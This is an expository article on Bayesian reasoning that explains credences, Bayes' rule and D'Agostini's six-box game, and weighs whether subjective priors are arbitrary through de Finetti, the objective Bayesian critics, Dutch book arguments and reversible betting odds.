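# Subjective and arbitrary priors in Bayesian reasoning

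## Degrees of belief, priors and Bayes' rule

Bayesian reasoning is a method for revising degrees of belief using new evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on the subject appeared posthumously in 1763. Scientists, statisticians, doctors and philosophers use it to weigh hypotheses against data. The method starts from a *prior*, which is how strongly a person believed each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Two people with different priors can see the same evidence, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still disagree. Critics have therefore long complained that Bayesian conclusions rest on something merely personal or, worse, arbitrary. Bayesians disagree about whether these are the same complaint.

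### Credences and Bayes' rule

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. The physicist D'Agostini (1999), in *Teaching statistics in the physics curriculum*, explains these numbers using an urn. Someone with a credence of 80% in a proposition is as confident of it as of drawing a white ball from an urn that contains 100 balls, 80 of them white.

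Credences have to obey the probability axioms. No credence can be negative, and the credences in all the possibilities must add up to 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. Someone who is 75% confident of rain tomorrow and 30% confident of no rain breaks these rules, because the two numbers should add up to 100%. Bayesians call credences that obey the axioms *coherent*. The usual argument for coherence is that people who lack it will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Coherence requires only that credences obey the axioms, so someone can coherently be 99% sure that the Moon is hollow, as long as they are 1% confident that it isn't.

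Evidence enters through conditional probability. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the share of B's probability in which A is also true:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is not 0.

If a person gives 30% to rain tomorrow and 12% to rain with thunder, their credence in thunder given rain is 12/30, or 40%. Now take a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E. The definition gives two expressions for the probability that both are true: P(H | E) × P(E), and P(E | H) × P(H). Setting them equal and dividing by P(E) yields Bayes' theorem:

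P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the prior. P(E | H), the *likelihood*, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E), the *posterior*, is the credence in H after taking the evidence into account.

Everything so far is algebra, but Bayes' rule, which philosophers also call conditionalization, is an instruction for changing beliefs. A person who learns E and nothing more should adopt their old credence in H given E as their new credence in H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this without a formula, as a procedure in which the person lowers their credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1. When the next piece of evidence arrives, the posterior becomes the new prior, so "prior" always means prior to some particular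 evidence.

### Six boxes

D'Agostini teaches these ideas with a game. Six boxes look the same from outside, and each holds five balls. One box has no white balls and five black ones, the next has one white and four black, and so on up to a box with five white. Somebody picks a box at random, and nobody may look inside. How confident should an onlooker be that a ball drawn from it will be white?

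The onlooker has no reason to favour any box, so each gets a prior of 1/6. The probability of white is 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 or 1, depending on the box. Weighting each by 1/6 and adding them gives an overall probability of 1/2.

Somebody now draws a ball, shows that it is white, and puts it back. Bayes' rule gives a new credence for each box:

| White balls in the box | Prior | Probability of drawing white | Prior × probability | Posterior |
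|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/30 | 1/15 (6.7%) |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2/5 | 2/30 | 2/15 (13.3%) |
| 3 | 1/6 | 3/5 | 3/30 | 3/15 (20%) |
| 4 | 1/6 | 4/5 | 4/30 | 4/15 (26.7%) |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1 | 5/30 | 5/15 (33.3%) |

The products add up to 15/30, which is the 50% probability of white from before the draw, and dividing each product by that total gives the posterior. The all-white box is now five times as probable as the box with a single white ball, because it yields white five times as often. To find the probability that the next ball will also be white, the onlooker weights each box's chance of yielding white by its posterior: (1×1 + 2×2 + 3×3 + 4×4 + 5×5) / 75 = 55/75, or about 73%.

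People seldom reach this answer unaided. D'Agostini (2016), in *Probability, propensity and probabilities of propensities (and of probabilities)*, reports that most people in the audience rule out the all-black box, treat the other five as equally probable, and count 15 white balls among the remaining 25, which gives 60%. That would be correct if somebody had removed the all-black box beforehand and then picked one of the other five. It is wrong here because drawing a white ball also makes the boxes with more white balls more probable. After twenty white balls in a row, nobody would still consider the five boxes equally probable (Bayes' rule gives the all-white box 98.9%), and twenty draws could not have that effect unless each one, including the first, shifted the probabilities.

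No box contains 73% white balls. D'Agostini (2000) points out in *Role and Meaning of Subjective Probability* that in a very long series of draws from the chosen box, the share of white would settle near 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, and never near 73%. Yet hardly anyone who follows the calculation disputes the answer of 73%. The number describes what a particular person knows at a particular time. A newcomer who hasn't heard about the white ball will answer 50%, and that answer is right for the newcomer, just as 73% is right for those who saw the draw.

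People's knowledge of the set-up matters as much as the draws they see. In a variant that D'Agostini suggests, somebody fills a box with five balls taken at random from a large bag in which half the balls are white and half are black. The probability of white on the first draw is still 50%, but mixed boxes are now much more probable than pure ones. On average, ten in every 32 boxes filled this way will hold three white balls, and only one will hold five. After one white ball is drawn, the probability that all five are white is about 6%, compared with 33% in the original game, and the probability of a second white ball is 60%, compared with 73%. The evidence and the rule are the same in both games, so the whole difference comes from the prior.

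### How much the prior can matter

A second form of Bayes' rule shows the prior's share in the result more clearly. It uses odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival, so that 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 1% is odds of 1 to 99:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The evidence affects the comparison only through this ratio, however small the likelihoods themselves are. D'Agostini (2017), in *More lessons from the six box toy experiment*, simulated 100 draws from the box with one white ball and got 18 white. The chance of that exact sequence was only about 3 in 10²¹ even from the right box, but this was about 67,000 times greater than its chance from the box with two white balls. With equal priors, the posterior odds are therefore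 about 67,000 to 1 in favour of the box with one white ball. Evidence therefore cannot count for a hypothesis in isolation. Unless the evidence rules the hypothesis out, someone has to specify a rival and work out how probable the evidence would be under it.

Take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 and apply it to different priors:

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
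| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | about 9% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | about 53% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | about 91% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 90 to 1 | about 99% |

Medical tests often have ratios of about this size. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, use a mammogram that detects 90% of breast cancers and gives a false alarm in 9% of healthy women, a ratio of 10. With a prevalence of 1%, ten women in every 1,000 have cancer and nine of them test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 healthy women. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 9 in 98 chance of having cancer, or about 9%. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, applies one prostate test, with a ratio of about 10.3, to two men. A positive result raises the probability from an assumed prior of 80% to about 98% for an 80-year-old with symptoms,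 and from an assumed prior of 0.5% to just under 5% for a 25-year-old.

These priors come from counts of patients, or at least from a doctor's experience, and few people would object to using them. A prior of zero is more of a problem because zero times any ratio is zero, so no evidence can raise it. Suppose an onlooker at the six-box game decides from the start that nobody would fill a box with only white balls, and gives that box a credence of 0 and the other five 1/5 each. After a hundred white balls in a row, the onlooker will be almost certain that the box is the one with four white balls, and will give 80% to white on the next draw. A thousand more white balls will not change that 80%. A credence of zero is harmless when evidence has brought it there. In D'Agostini's simulated run of 100 draws, the first sixteen balls were black, which raised the probability of the all-black box to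 97%. The seventeenth was white, and the probability correctly dropped to zero, because an all-black box cannot produce a white ball.

### The problem of the priors

The game is an easy case because whoever arranges it also supplies the prior. Few real questions come with a prior, and the axioms and Bayes' rule don't determine one. Philosophers ask which rules, if any, govern a person's prior besides the axioms, and they call this the *problem of the priors*.

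An arbitrary prior sometimes does little harm. General relativity predicted that light bends near the Sun, and astronomers observed the bending during the eclipse of 1919. When a hypothesis entails the evidence in this way, learning the evidence raises the credence in the hypothesis from any prior above zero, as long as the evidence was not already certain. The prior affects only how much the credence rises.

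Most evidence is less tightly connected to the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a field researcher who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, and wonders whether the next one will be black. That hypothesis neither entails nor rules out that the first hundred were black. Whether the researcher should now be more confident in it, less confident or equally confident depends entirely on the prior.

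Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, shrinks the puzzle to two emeralds, each either green or blue. There are four possible sequences, and a prior is any way of dividing 100% among them:

| Prior | Green, green | Green, blue | Blue, green | Blue, blue | Second green, after a first green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence equal | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Matching pairs favoured | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
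| Mixed pairs favoured | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

All three priors are coherent, and all three give each emerald a 50% chance of being green before either is seen. After seeing one green emerald, a person who favours matching pairs thinks the second is more likely to be green than before, and a person who favours mixed pairs thinks it is less likely. A person who treats every sequence as equally probable learns nothing about the second emerald from the first. Neth notes that the same holds for longer series, so after seeing 99 green emeralds in a series of 100, this person still gives the last one a 50% chance of being green.

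The same can happen with the ravens. A birdwatcher might be certain, for whatever reason, that a valley holds 200 ravens and that exactly half of them are black. This person would start out 50% confident that the next raven will be black, become less confident with each new black raven, and after seeing 100 different black ones be certain that the next new raven will be some other colour. The axioms and Bayes' rule allow this.

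Lowering the probability of an outcome after seeing it is sometimes correct, so it is hard to forbid outright. Yudkowsky's essay *Inductive Bias* describes an urn of ten balls from which someone draws without putting any back. A person who knows that the urn holds five red and five white balls will, after three red draws, correctly put the chance of another red at 2/7. A person who knows only that each ball had the same unknown chance of being red, with every value of that chance equally probable, will put it at 4/5 after the same draws. Both started at 50%. A prior therefore sets both the probability for the first ball and how a person will respond to every sequence of draws that might follow. Two people can agree on the first probability and disagree about all the rest.

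Bayesians disagree about which general rules, if any, should constrain priors beyond coherence. Subjective Bayesians accept few or none, so in their view two people can start from different priors without either having made a mistake. Objective Bayesians hold that further rules narrow the choice, in the strictest version to a single prior for each state of information. The review *The Bayesian Way* (2025) reports that statisticians call priors "subjective" when they come from expert knowledge. In statistics, "objective" priors are those an analyst selects by a formal criterion, such as adding as little information as possible.

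## What "subjective" and "arbitrary" mean

When statisticians call a prior "subjective" because an expert supplied it, they are describing where the number came from. Philosophers use the word in three other ways, and arguments about whether priors are arbitrary often switch from one of these to another.

### Three senses of "subjective"

Every credence is *personal*, in that somebody holds it. A credence of 70% in rain is a fact about someone's state of mind. An objective chance, by contrast, would be a probability that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Many physicists believe that a radium atom has such a chance of decaying in the next hour.

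A credence is *information-relative* if its right value depends on what the person knows. In the six-box game, the newcomer's 50% and the onlooker's 73% were both right because the two people knew different things. The set-up fixed both answers, so neither person was free to choose another.

A credence is *underdetermined* if the evidence leaves more than one value open, so that two people with the same evidence can disagree without either having made a mistake. Subjective and objective Bayesians can both accept that credences are personal and depend on the information a person has, but they disagree about how often credences are underdetermined. In *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, de Canson (2020) calls a credence function "objectively evaluable" if disagreement about its values means that somebody is at fault, and separates this from whether a probability represents anything outside the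 mind. An objective Bayesian can therefore hold that a prior exists only in someone's head and still has just one correct value.

### Four senses of "arbitrary"

A prior is *unconstrained* if any other number would have been just as good. It is *groundless* if the person holds it for no reason that bears on whether the proposition is true. It is *unresponsive* if no evidence would change it, like the credence of zero that one onlooker gave to the all-white box. A prior can be arbitrary in only one of these senses. For example, someone may invent a prior of 40% on no grounds and still revise it carefully as evidence comes in.

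A prior is *description-dependent* if it changes with an irrelevant choice of wording or variable. Suppose a car takes between one and two minutes to cover a mile, and an onlooker who knows nothing else spreads their credence evenly over the possible times. They will give 50% to a time under a minute and a half. A second onlooker with the same information spreads credence evenly over the possible speeds, which range from 30 to 60 miles an hour. A minute and a half corresponds to 40 miles an hour, so this onlooker will give about 67% to the same event. Both follow a rule that seems to leave nothing to personal judgement, so a prior can still be arbitrary when a rule replaces judgement.

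A prior can also be subjective in every sense without being arbitrary in any, so no sense of "subjective" entails any sense of "arbitrary". Suppose two doctors read the same notes on a patient with pneumonia. One gives 60% to recovery within a week, the other gives 70%, and the notes permit either number. Each credence is personal, information-relative and underdetermined. Yet neither doctor thinks 5% would have been just as good. Both can cite the patient's age, the fever and similar patients they have treated, and both would lower their number after a bad X-ray. Neither would answer differently if asked about 168 hours instead of a week.

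An objective Bayesian may object that the notes never leave such room. This objection affects only the underdetermined sense, because the newcomer's 50% in the six-box game is personal and information-relative, but nobody considers it arbitrary.

### Five people and their priors

Four people in the same valley each assign a 70% probability to rain tomorrow. A meteorologist found that rain followed 70% of past days with similar pressure and wind. A farmer who has forecast well for decades looked at the evening sky, but cannot say what the signs are. A third person drew a slip marked "70%" from a hat. The fourth has a parched garden and wants it to rain. A fifth person, asked about something else, is 99% sure that the Moon is made of cheese. All five are coherent, since each assigns the remaining probability to the claim being false.

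Whether a prior is unconstrained depends on which rules people ought to follow. If coherence is the only rule, all five priors are unconstrained, including the meteorologist's, because any other number would have passed too. The remaining senses of "arbitrary" do separate the five:

| Source of the prior | Groundless? | Unresponsive? | Description-dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather records | No | No | Only if an irrelevant choice decides which days count as similar |
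| The farmer's eye | No | No | No |
| The hat | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| The wish for rain | Yes, if the person really believes the 70% | Only if the wish overrides later evidence | No |
| The cheese belief | Yes, for an adult with ordinary information | In practice, often | No |

The meteorologist's prior has the clearest grounds, though it also depends on judgment. Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, asks for the probability that a student called Thomas will fail a statistics exam. One could use Thomas's failure rate on other papers, other students' failure rate on this paper, the overall rate for all students on all papers, or some combination. Thomas may also have sat the exam before. Each rate can be found by counting, but somebody has to decide which to use. Similarly, the meteorologist has to decide which past days resemble today. The records may therefore not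 determine a single prior, but they still provide grounds for one.

The farmer is a harder case because they can't explain their number beyond saying that it looks like rain. They still have a reason for it, because the number depends on the sky, and the sky bears on whether it will rain. Under a different sky, they would have said 10%. The person with the hat can describe exactly how they got their number but has no reason for it, since the slip would have read 70% under any sky.

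Several writers on probability allow for people like the farmer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes how Frank Ramsey, a founder of subjective Bayesianism, assessed habits of forming opinions, such as concluding that a toadstool is probably unwholesome because it is yellow. In general, the best credence for someone with this habit is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome, even if the person cannot defend the habit. D'Agostini, in *Overcoming priors anxiety*, gives a more everyday example. Someone measuring a length with a ruler checks several times that the zero mark lines up, and unconsciously uses those checks when judging how far off the result might be. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, reports that Bruno de Finetti, another founder of the subjective school, allowed background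 knowledge to include experience that a person cannot express in propositions.

None of this helps a stranger decide whether to trust the farmer. A fraud would give the same answer, and so would a sincere neighbour who feels just as sure but picks up nothing from the sky. People may not know that their own confidence is groundless. To tell the farmer from the neighbour, the stranger would have to know how their earlier forecasts turned out.

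The person with the hat happens to have the same number as the meteorologist, so the fault lies in how the person arrived at it. The prior also depends on how the question is worded. If the question had been whether tomorrow would stay dry, the same slip would have given 70% for dry weather and 30% for rain. The person can still respond correctly to evidence, because Bayes' rule works the same way on a good prior and a bad one. If a morning satellite picture is three times as probable before a wet day as before a dry one, the rule takes both the meteorologist and the person with the hat from 70% to 87.5%.

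The gardener's 70% could be only a stated number or a real credence. If the gardener says 70% but privately expects rain with a credence of 30%, then 70% is not a prior, and the question of arbitrariness concerns the 30%. D'Agostini wants people to keep belief apart from wish or convenience, and thinks the idea of a coherent bet helps them do so and separates the subjective from the arbitrary. If instead the wish has produced a real credence of 70%, the prior is groundless, because the wish explains why the gardener holds it but has no bearing on the weather.

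The cheese believer's prior can have some basis. A small child whose parents have seriously said that the Moon is cheese has a reason to think it true, since parents are usually right about such things. An adult with ordinary information has no such reason. Evidence can lower even a 99% prior. If the rock that astronauts brought back is 10,000 times more probable on a rocky Moon than on a cheese one, learning of it should reduce 99% to about 1%. An adult who already knows about the rock and is still 99% sure can be coherent, but only if they started at about 99.9999% or suspect that the astronauts faked the rock, which would make it weak evidence.

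### De Finetti on evaluating probabilities

De Finetti, an Italian mathematician, is the Bayesian whom critics most often accuse of letting people believe whatever they like. He wrote in 1931 that objective probability never exists. He defined every probability as a particular person's confidence in an event, given the information they have at the time. This definition allows probabilities for events that happen only once. One of Dawid's examples is Barack Obama's remark that the operation against Osama bin Laden was a 55/45 situation. Nobody could repeat the operation and count the successes, but Obama could still be 55% confident that it would succeed.

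De Finetti denied that probabilities exist in the outside world, but he took seriously the problem of evaluating them well and did not conclude that one evaluation is as good as another. Dawid and Galavotti (2009), in *De Finetti's Subjectivism, Objective Probability, and the Empirical Validation of Probability Assessments*, describe him as an opponent of "objectivism" and not of objectivity. In the passages that Dawid quotes, de Finetti divides every evaluation into an objective component, the known data and facts, and a subjective one, the opinion about unknown facts that a person forms from them. The weather records are part of the objective component, and the meteorologist's decision about which days are similar is part of the subjective one. Dawid adds that de Finetti thought some forecasters were better than others and wanted people to compare their forecasts with what happened.

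Berkovitz argues that de Finetti's critics confuse what a probability is with how a person should arrive at one. De Finetti himself warned against treating a subjective choice as arbitrary and so making it carelessly, and against mechanically applying a standard procedure to avoid the effort of choosing. He advised people to consider every aspect of a problem, allow for possibilities they might have missed, compare the case with others, and look for the reasons behind other people's evaluations. He also distinguished updating an opinion on new evidence, which Bayes' rule does, from revising it, which people need to do when they discover that an earlier evaluation, such as a prior, was careless.

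He acknowledged how far real people fall short of this. A person's mood, he said, can change from one moment to the next and influence their evaluation. To that extent the evaluation is groundless, since a good mood is no evidence about tomorrow's weather. Berkovitz accepts that when information is insufficient, the choice of a probability may be somewhat arbitrary, and the result may have little or no value as a guide. He adds that this applies to posteriors as much as to priors, and that estimates of objective probabilities are no more reliable in such conditions.

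The young de Finetti is harder to defend. In a 1931 essay discussed in Elliot's *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability* (2019), de Finetti denied that there are objective reasons to call someone superstitious for believing that eclipses cause wars. Elliot concedes that "anything goes" may have been close to de Finetti's position at the time. On Elliot's reading, the later work kept a more modest idea, that neither raw data nor the rules of logic contain a ready-made proof that a person's opinion is unreasonable. One has to argue with the person, using data and sometimes formal rules.

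### The charge that "anything goes"

The philosopher Jon Williamson, an objective Bayesian, takes the opposite view. In a passage Elliot quotes, he complains that the strictly subjective view counts people as perfectly rational even if they firmly believe the Moon is made of blue cheese, as long as they give correspondingly little credence to the claim that it isn't. More recently, in *Bayesianism from a philosophical perspective and its application to medicine* (2022), he writes that subjective Bayesians consider any prior rationally permissible.

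Alan Hájek writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that de Finetti's style of Bayesianism licenses states of mind that we would normally call crazy, such as certainty that a particular sentence in the encyclopedia rules the universe. Some subjectivists add a rule called regularity, which forbids a credence of zero in anything possible. Hájek finds the result no better, because someone who is 99.9% sure that the sentence rules the universe can then count as rational, while someone who gives the idea zero credence counts as irrational.

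In Jonathan Weisberg's version, which Elliot answers at length, someone is very confident that a coin will land heads, and the only reason they can offer is their low confidence in tails. Their credences add up to 1, but this doesn't make them seem any more reasonable. Weisberg concludes that Bayesians should add further formal rules.

Few people hold the position these critics attack. De Canson calls it radical subjective Bayesianism, the view that no coherent credence about things not yet observed is any more justified than another, and knows of no philosopher who has defended it in print. According to de Canson, even Ramsey and de Finetti shy away from it. De Canson still tries to show its appeal. If a credence is justified only when a person's means of inquiry warrant it, and no means of inquiry reach the unobserved, then confidence that bread will go on nourishing people is no better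 justified than confidence that it will stop. Anyone who accepts this argument must also accept that the cheese believer's expectations about the next Moon rock are no less justified than a geologist's, since all expectations about the unobserved are equally unjustified.

Elliot replies on de Finetti's behalf that coherence is necessary for rationality but was never meant to be sufficient. It is a logic for uncertain beliefs, so it tells people which credences fit together without telling them which to have. Ordinary logic is similar. If everything orbiting the Earth is made of cheese, and the Moon orbits the Earth, then the Moon is made of cheese. The argument is valid, and nobody blames logic for the conclusion. Elliot also rejects the step from Weisberg's example to more formal rules, because it assumes that people without a formal rule have no reason for their credence. The farmer is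 a counterexample, as are most experts, whose knowledge would be extremely hard to turn into general rules.

The reply works against the claim that subjective Bayesians must approve of the cheese believer. They can say that this person's credences fit together but that the person is still unreasonable. Berkovitz would agree, but for a different reason. He thinks de Finetti's theory is more than a logic, because it also requires that probabilities come from careful inductive reasoning. On his reading, the cheese believer violates a requirement of the theory itself, whereas Elliot holds that the standard this person fails lies outside the theory.

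Hájek also identifies a weak point in the comparison with logic. Ordinary beliefs can be tested for truth as well as consistency, and the cheese argument fails the test of truth because its first premise is false. But a credence of 70% in rain is neither true nor false, and de Finetti denied that there is an objective chance for it to match. Hájek therefore thinks an extreme subjectivist has no way to tell good coherent credences from bad ones.

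Elliot accepts the main point behind this worry. He writes that, as far as the formal theory goes, anything goes, and people must use tools from outside it to decide which credences have better support. A subjective Bayesian has to draw on knowledge of Moon rock to criticize the cheese believer, because the probability axioms give no grounds for criticism. De Finetti's advice about careful evaluation doesn't provide a test either, since the cheese believer could follow all of it and still be 99% sure. Objective Bayesians such as the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who considered merely personal priors arbitrary, want further rules to fill the gap. Even rules would have trouble with the valley, where four people hold the same 70% credence and only two have grounds for it. Telling them apart requires looking at how each person arrived at the 70% or how often it rains when they say it.

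## Coherent betting odds: what they exclude and what they allow

A stranger who doubts the farmer or the cheese believer can ask for a bet instead of an explanation. D'Agostini's view that the coherent bet separates the subjective from the arbitrary depends on two ideas. De Finetti designed a kind of bet to measure how strongly a person believes something, and people whose odds break the probability axioms can be made to lose money whatever happens.

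### De Finetti's reversible bet

Ramsey and de Finetti developed the subjective theory independently in the late 1920s, and both needed a way to put a number on a belief. Strength of feeling is a poor measure. Gillies points out in *The subjective theory* that people cutting a slice of bread are very confident it will nourish them and not poison them, but they usually feel nothing about it. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is roughly the extent to which someone is prepared to act on it. Bets are convenient actions to study because they have a price.

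A forecaster who knows which side of a bet they will take has a reason to misstate their price. Suppose they are 70% confident of rain, and a ticket pays $100 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. They have a reason to name a low price, such as $20, if they know they will buy the ticket, and a high one, such as $95, if they know they will sell it. De Finetti's solution was to make the forecaster name a single price before an opponent decides whether they must buy or sell at that price and how large the bet will be.

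Under these rules, naming $20 is risky because the opponent may pay $20 for a ticket the forecaster thinks is worth $70. Naming $95 is risky because the forecaster may have to pay $95 for it. The forecaster expects to break even on both sides only at $70. If S is the payout and q is the price as a fraction of the payout, the forecaster gains S × (1 − q) if it rains and loses S × q if it doesn't. A negative S swaps the two sides. De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the q they would choose under these rules.

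Gillies compares this to asking a share dealer what a share is worth. The dealer will quote a low figure to a customer who says they want to sell and a high one to a customer who says they want to buy. If the customer doesn't say which, the dealer has no reason to shade the figure either way.

### Dutch books

Someone who is 75% confident of rain and 30% confident of no rain will pay $75 for a $100 ticket on rain and $30 for a $100 ticket on no rain. The tickets cost $105 together, and exactly one of them will pay $100, so the person loses $5 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that are each acceptable at a person's own odds but together guarantee a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

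This book works even with ordinary bets, because the credences add up to more than 100%. Suppose instead that a forecaster is 40% confident of rain and 50% confident of no rain. As a buyer, this forecaster would do very well, paying $90 for a pair of tickets that is certain to bring in $100. The trouble comes when the opponent chooses the other side and buys both tickets from the forecaster:

| The forecaster's bets | If it rains | If it stays dry |
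|---|---|---|
| Sells a $100 ticket on rain for $40 | −$60 | +$40 |
| Sells a $100 ticket on no rain for $50 | +$50 | −$50 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 |

The forecaster has taken in $90 and must pay out $100. An opponent who could only sell tickets could not exploit these odds, so the bet has to be reversible.

The argument works for any number of possibilities. Suppose exactly one of n possibilities is true, and a forecaster's prices for them, as fractions of the payout, are q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ. The opponent sells the forecaster a ticket with the same payout S on each one. The forecaster pays S × (q₁ + … + qₙ) in total and gets back S, so the opponent's gain is

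S × (q₁ + … + qₙ − 1).

If the prices add up to more than 1, the opponent's gain is positive for any positive S. If they add up to less than 1, the opponent can still guarantee a gain by making S negative, which means buying the tickets instead of selling them. The prices must add up to exactly 1 to rule out a certain gain.

The rule for "either one or the other" follows from this. Suppose rain and snow cannot both happen. The prices for rain, snow and neither must add up to 1, and so must the prices for "rain or snow" and neither. Both sums include the price for neither, so the price for "rain or snow" must equal the price for rain plus the price for snow.

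So far this shows only that a person has to obey the addition rule to avoid a Dutch book. It doesn't yet show that obeying the rule is enough. Gillies also proves this converse. Suppose the prices do add up to 1, and let the opponent choose any stakes S₁, S₂ and so on, of different sizes and on either side. If possibility i turns out to be true, the opponent's gain is

Gᵢ = (q₁S₁ + … + qₙSₙ) − Sᵢ.

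Suppose we average the opponent's possible gains, weighting each by the forecaster's credence in that possibility. Because the credences add up to 1, the average is (q₁S₁ + … + qₙSₙ) − (q₁S₁ + … + qₙSₙ), which is zero. An average of positive numbers cannot be zero, so at least one of the possible gains must be zero or negative. The opponent therefore cannot choose stakes that guarantee a gain.

Conditional credences need a bet that the two sides call off, with a refund, if the condition fails. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to rain and 12% to rain with thunder, but 50% to thunder given rain instead of the 40% that the first two numbers require. Then the opponent can arrange these bets:

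| The forecaster's bets | No rain | Rain and thunder | Rain without thunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a $100 ticket on thunder for $50, with a refund if there is no rain | $0 | +$50 | −$50 |
| Buys a $50 ticket on rain for $15 | −$15 | +$35 | +$35 |
| Sells a $100 ticket on rain with thunder for $12 | +$12 | −$88 | +$12 |
| Total | −$3 | −$3 | −$3 |

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) notes that the philosopher David Lewis extended the idea to changes of belief over time. Suppose the forecaster gives the correct 40% to thunder given rain, but plans to move to 50% if it rains. The opponent buys the refundable thunder ticket from the forecaster for $40 now and, if it rains, sells it back for $50, so the forecaster loses $10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The opponent also sells the forecaster a $10 ticket on rain for $3, so the forecaster loses $3 overall whether or not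 it rains. People who plan to update by Bayes' rule can't be made to lose this way.

### What is wrong with being open to a Dutch book

Few people will ever meet an opponent who arranges such bets, and those who do can refuse them. The forecaster who has just bought a rain ticket for $75 can see that buying a second ticket for $30 would guarantee a loss. Why should the possibility of a Dutch book matter to anyone who doesn't gamble?

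Ramsey's answer was that the loss is only a symptom of inconsistency. A pair of tickets, one on rain and one on no rain, is the same as $100 in cash. Someone who would sell the tickets for $40 and $50 but would not sell $100 for $90 has put two values on one thing. This answer assumes that the value of the pair is the sum of the values of the separate tickets. Elliot reports that de Finetti called this assumption "rigidity", and argues that it makes the proof circular, because the prices add up only if the person's values already do. The assumption is reasonable for small sums but can fail for large ones. Someone who needs exactly $100 for an urgent train journey may value two $50 notes at much more than twice the value of one.

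Some philosophers want a reason for coherence that has nothing to do with money, because a belief can be practical to hold without being reasonable. They argue from accuracy instead. Count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, and treat a credence as an estimate of that number. One way to measure the error is to square the distance between the estimate and the truth. The forecaster with credences of 40% and 50% does worse on this measure than someone with 45% and 55%, whatever the weather:

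| Credences in rain and in no rain | Total error if it rains | Total error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 |
| 45% and 55% | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

Pettigrew's *Should we agree?* (2022) sets out the general result, which holds for a whole family of error measures. Every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate however things turn out, and no coherent set has such a rival. The accuracy argument therefore avoids the complications of betting but, like the betting argument, excludes only incoherent credences.

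### D'Agostini's argument

D'Agostini wants the coherent bet to do more than this. The target is Jaynes, who called merely personal priors "basically arbitrary and undefined". D'Agostini answers in *Role and Meaning of Subjective Probability* that Jaynes has confused the subjective with the arbitrary. The argument runs like this:

1. People can express their beliefs as betting odds, whatever the beliefs are about.
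2. If the bet is reversible, people have to state the odds they really believe.
3. People who are coherent have to take into account everything that bears on the odds, including the knowledge that somebody else might offer different ones.
4. So a coherent person's probabilities are subjective but not arbitrary.

D'Agostini uses "coherence" to mean this whole practice of betting in good faith, not only agreement with the probability axioms. The Dutch book theorems, however, concern only the axioms.

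### Beliefs as odds

D'Agostini wishes that physicists would report all their results the way the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace reported his estimate of Saturn's mass. Laplace expressed his confidence as odds, saying it was a bet of 10,000 to 1 that the error was less than a hundredth of the value. Everybody understands such a statement, though nobody in Laplace's time could have settled the bet.

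Real bets reveal beliefs less clearly. Someone with £500 in savings would be foolish to stake it all on tomorrow's weather, even at odds they consider fair. Ramsey pointed out that people may not bother to think when the stakes are tiny. A cautious person might offer at most $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, but want at least $60 to sell one. Neither price reflects their credence in heads, which is presumably 50%. Share dealers similarly quote different prices for buying and selling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who finds gambling so stressful that they would turn down a cheap ticket on something they are nearly sure of.

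Ramsey proposed measuring stakes in utility, or how much a person values an outcome, instead of in money. Gillies doubts that anyone can put the pleasure of an hour's swimming and an hour's reading on one scale. He prefers money stakes that are small enough to do no harm but large enough to make people think. That seems a fair reply for an experiment with willing participants, but it does not help with the person who hates gambling. Gillies also accepts that bets cannot measure belief in a universal scientific law. Someone who bets that all ravens everywhere are black can lose if a white one appears, but can never collect, since there might always be another raven to check.

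Another problem is that a bet can change the belief it is supposed to measure. Elliot's example is a large bet on whether the bettor will sleep for eight hours tonight, which might well keep them awake. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, treat this as a fundamental difficulty. A betting price reflects how likely the person thinks the event would be if they bet on it, which can differ from how likely they think it is.

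D'Agostini avoids most of these problems by calling the bets "virtual". D'Agostini says that real bets are delicate decisions that depend on more than belief. In a virtual bet, people ask themselves which odds they would consider fair in either direction, with no money at stake. They don't have to worry about losing their savings, and they can consider fair odds on Saturn's mass or a law of nature without anyone having to settle the bet.

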